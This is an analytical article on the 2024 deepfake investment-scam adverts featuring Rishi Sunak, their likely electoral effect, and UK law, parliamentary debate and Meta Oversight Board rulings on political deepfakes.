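The adverts almost certainly did not change the result of the general election of 4 July 2024, and nothing suggests that anyone meant them to. Fenimore Harper was more worried that someone who wanted to change votes might copy the fraudsters, who had cheaply bought an audience for a fake prime minister. The firm expected more AI misinformation campaigns in 2024 and called on social media companies to do more to find and remove deepfakes of politicians before the election.

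That warning is easy to confuse with the claims that the adverts were meant to influence voters and that, whatever their makers intended, they damaged Sunak. The evidence for each is very different.

### Were the adverts political?

Both scripts steer viewers towards depositing money, and neither mentions an election, a party or voting. The December script flatters Sunak by claiming he has found a way to protect ordinary people from inflation. Nobody trying to bring down his government would have paid to spread that. The January script accuses him of secret earnings, but the fake Sunak starts explaining them away about half a minute in, and most of the remaining three minutes is a sales pitch.

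The fraudsters' choice of other public figures also suggests a commercial motive. They used Elon Musk and Martin Lewis before they used Sunak, and they used Keir Starmer, his main opponent, to sell the same kind of scheme. Fenimore Harper described the campaign as a scam to take people's money. There is no sign that it was a political operation disguised as a fraud.

### Could they have hurt Sunak anyway?

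People who spread falsehoods for money can still affect politics. Fenimore Harper gave the example of teenagers in Macedonia who spread fake news to earn advertising revenue and reached millions of people during the 2016 US presidential election.

The scandal script could have done this kind of accidental damage. It opens with the accusation, so anyone who scrolled past after ten seconds heard that the prime minister had been secretly making a fortune, but missed his excuse and the sales pitch that might have revealed the fraud. Sunak was a rich former hedge fund manager, and the story fitted what some voters already disliked about him. The firm also noted that an Instagram page had caused a surge in searches for "Rishi Sunak Trading Ban" on the day he first discussed the timing of the election. The surge does not show that people believed the rumour, because people also search for rumours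 they doubt.

The campaign was too small to have mattered much nationally. Even on the generous assumptions that all 462,000 views, the firm's maximum, came from different voters and that one in a hundred of them switched from the Conservatives to Labour as a result, 4,620 votes would have changed. That is about seven in each of the UK's 650 constituencies if they were evenly spread. Seven switched votes change the gap between two parties by 14, and the closest result in the country was in Hendon, where Labour beat the Conservatives by 15.

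The Conservatives were also about 20 points behind Labour in the polls when the adverts ran, and the election was six months away.

Nobody measured what viewers believed, so even the direction of any effect is uncertain. Some people who saw through the fake may have felt sorry for Sunak, and some who believed the December version may have thought better of him, at least until they lost money. Fenimore Harper did not report how many views each script received. A researcher could have shown the scandal script to a random half of a group of volunteers and then asked everyone in the group how much they trusted Sunak, but there is no sign that anyone did.

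### Could someone else have used the same method?

Fenimore Harper's main argument was that political deepfakes could be spread cheaply, and this is by far its best-supported claim. Someone had shown British users a fake prime minister for a month, using other people's pages. The firm wrote that a false endorsement could reach several thousand people for under £1,000. Its own totals suggest that this estimate was too cautious, and that £1,000 would buy tens of thousands of views. In April 2024 the firm followed up with an exercise on the cost of making political deepfakes.

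Showing one advert to each of the UK's roughly 48 million registered voters would cost around £1.3 million, at a very rough £28 per thousand views. A foreign government could easily afford that, but would find it harder to get the campaign past Meta. The Sunak adverts were mostly tiny, and a larger operation would give moderators, journalists and the opposing party far more to notice.

An attacker could have chosen a platform that published less information about its adverts. According to Fenimore Harper, in January 2024 Twitter's advert database covered only adverts shown in the EU, and TikTok had no comparable public library. The firm could find the Sunak adverts because Meta published more than its competitors.

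The adverts showed that deepfakes could reach an audience cheaply, but they are little evidence of whether a political deepfake would change votes. A single £250 deposit would more than cover the average cost of an advert, so a fraudster can succeed by fooling one viewer in several thousand. Someone trying to swing an election has to persuade far more voters, in the right constituencies, and those voters have to still believe the deepfake on polling day.

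### Fake audio and the imprint rule

Political fakes were already circulating in Britain without any advertising. *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes two audio clips from late 2023. In one, Starmer appeared to abuse his staff, and in the other, Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, appeared to suggest postponing Armistice Day commemorations in favour of a pro-Palestinian march. These clips were much closer to election interference than the Sunak adverts, because they attacked the politicians directly and were not made to sell anything.

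The clips were also harder to deal with than the adverts. Full Fact said both appeared to be fake but could not establish whether someone had used AI, edited a recording or hired an impersonator. X, formerly Twitter, refused to remove the Starmer clip because it could not prove that the recording was fake. A moderator can recognise a Quantum AI advert by its impossible returns or counterfeit BBC page, even if the voice is perfect, but a short recording of a politician swearing has no such clues.

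The government had set up a Defending Democracy Taskforce in 2022 and had a Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit to coordinate work on protecting elections. It issued guidance for candidates and officials, to be read alongside advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. In early 2024 most of the largest technology companies, including Meta, Google and X, signed an accord promising to tackle deceptive AI in elections. But according to Mishcon de Reya, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in February that it was "not yet possible to identify all AI-generated ...".

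Britain also had a new transparency rule, in force since November 2023. The Elections Act 2022 requires digital campaign material to carry an imprint with the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter published it. This helps voters when a real campaign group pays for an advert but would rather not be identified. Such a group has an address and usually a reputation, and the authorities can penalise it for omitting the imprint.

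An anonymous fraudster has no reason to comply with the imprint rule. They can omit the imprint or invent one, and if they hijacked the page, the most obvious suspect is its owner. The authorities would have to identify the fraudster before punishing them for a missing imprint, and could then charge them with fraud, which is far more serious. The rule probably did not cover the Sunak adverts anyway, because it applies to material meant to influence support for parties, candidates and the like, and these adverts were meant to collect deposits.

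### What happened in the campaign and afterwards

Fewer deepfakes appeared before the vote than many people had feared. In September 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, reported 16 confirmed cases of viral AI-made disinformation or deepfakes from the UK general election, and 11 from that summer's European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that any of them had measurably affected the results.

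A count of viral cases does not measure how many people believed each item, and it is likely to leave out fakes that spread through private messages. It might also have left out a campaign like the Sunak one, which consisted mostly of small adverts. Labour won by a landslide, so the lack of a measurable effect is weak evidence of what a well-timed fake could do in a close election.

Later evidence suggests that AI fakes have become a bigger problem in Britain, though it does not measure their effect on votes. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examined 112 false or misleading items that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantially false impression, and that 46 (41%) had real potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, from financial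 loss to social unrest. These figures are not rates for AI misinformation in general, because the items were not a representative sample. The researchers also rated potential harm with a model instead of observing actual harm.

### Why ministers rejected a ban

The government introduced the Representation of the People Bill, which changes election law, on 12 February 2026. Later that month, the charity Full Fact complained in its *Briefing on the Representation of the People Bill* (2026) that the Bill did little about misinformation. It told a parliamentary committee that key amendments on media literacy and online safety had failed because they were outside the Bill's scope. Much of the Bill is about political money. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), the official record of the Commons debate on 2 September, opens with a new clause that would stop parties accepting donations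 in cryptoassets.

On 30 November several members of the House of Lords called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that the Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika gave two examples from October 2025. One video appeared to show Catherine Connolly pulling out of Ireland's presidential election, which she later won. Another falsely claimed that the Conservative MP George Freeman was defecting to Reform UK.

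Freeman reported the video to the Metropolitan Police, who told him it did not meet the legal test for a crime. As Mortimer explains, the Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexualised deepfakes of politicians. A politician can sue for defamation, but this is expensive and the person behind the account is often anonymous. No one appears to have been prosecuted for malicious communications over political deepfakes.

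Full Fact points to an older law that comes closer, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which makes it a crime to publish false statements about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect an election result. But Freeman was a sitting MP, and no election was under way. The law would also have been a poor fit for the Sunak adverts. They made a false claim about his conduct, but the fraudsters wanted deposits and the election was months away.

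Ministers rejected the ban, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell whether content was made with AI. This is a serious difficulty for platforms, which have to decide quickly and with little information, as X's response to the Starmer clip showed. It is a weaker objection to a criminal offence. Freeman knew whether he had recorded an announcement, and a court could hear his evidence without needing software to analyse the video. Parliament could also base the offence on knowingly passing off a false recording as real, so prosecutors would not have to prove which tools someone had used.

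Another problem with a ban on every AI imitation is that it would cover obvious satire of politicians as well as deliberate deception. A narrower offence would need to define an intention to deceive and still do little against people whom the police cannot identify or reach. The peers were right about the gap in the law, but closing it would probably help more in cases like Freeman's than against an organised campaign from abroad.

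In UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*, Lord Doyle proposes extending the ban on political adverts on television and radio to online video and audio services. The Lords had not considered the amendment by 24 November. The amendment defines a political advert by its purpose, using the Elections Act 2022, so it would probably not cover investment scams that feature politicians. It could make paid political deepfakes easier to remove, because a platform could reject the advert without first deciding whether the video was genuine.

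### The Oversight Board's ruling

Meta's advertising policies already banned scam adverts like the Sunak ones, but an unpaid post containing a deepfake of a politician may not break any of its rules.

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) deals with a post of this kind. Meta created the Board to review its content decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The video looks realistic, but the sound does not quite match her face. The album containing it received more than 5,000 views. The councillor and another person reported the video and then appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case.

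Meta then decided that the video could stay up without an AI label. According to Meta's case page of the same title (2026), the company removes unwanted manipulated images of private adults but does not give adult public figures the same protection. Meta read the councillor's supposed words as a claim about some refugees, not all. It also thought the video was probably meant as comedy and unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter.

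On 17 September 2026 the Board overruled Meta and ordered it to remove the video. The majority thought the video broke Meta's rules against hate speech by accusing refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority considered it political speech about the councillor's supposed views. Most members would not have removed it as misinformation, but would have given it a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label, while another thought the potential harm justified removal, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

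So even the ruling against Meta did not establish that it must remove a fake video on the grounds that it shows a politician saying something they never said. The Board did call Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for the rapid rise of AI-generated content (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It made nine recommendations across this case and another about a young Muslim campaigner, and gave Meta 60 days to respond. It wanted Meta to use high-risk labels more widely, limit the spread of deceptive AI content and penalise accounts that repeatedly share it.

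If someone had cut the January Sunak video down to its opening accusation and posted it without paying to promote it, the rules on scam adverts would not have applied, because the clip would have contained no investment offer. Sunak is a public figure, and the clip attacks no protected group. Under the rules that the Board criticised, Meta might well have left it up, perhaps with a label, unless it decided that the clip threatened imminent physical harm or interfered with the political process.
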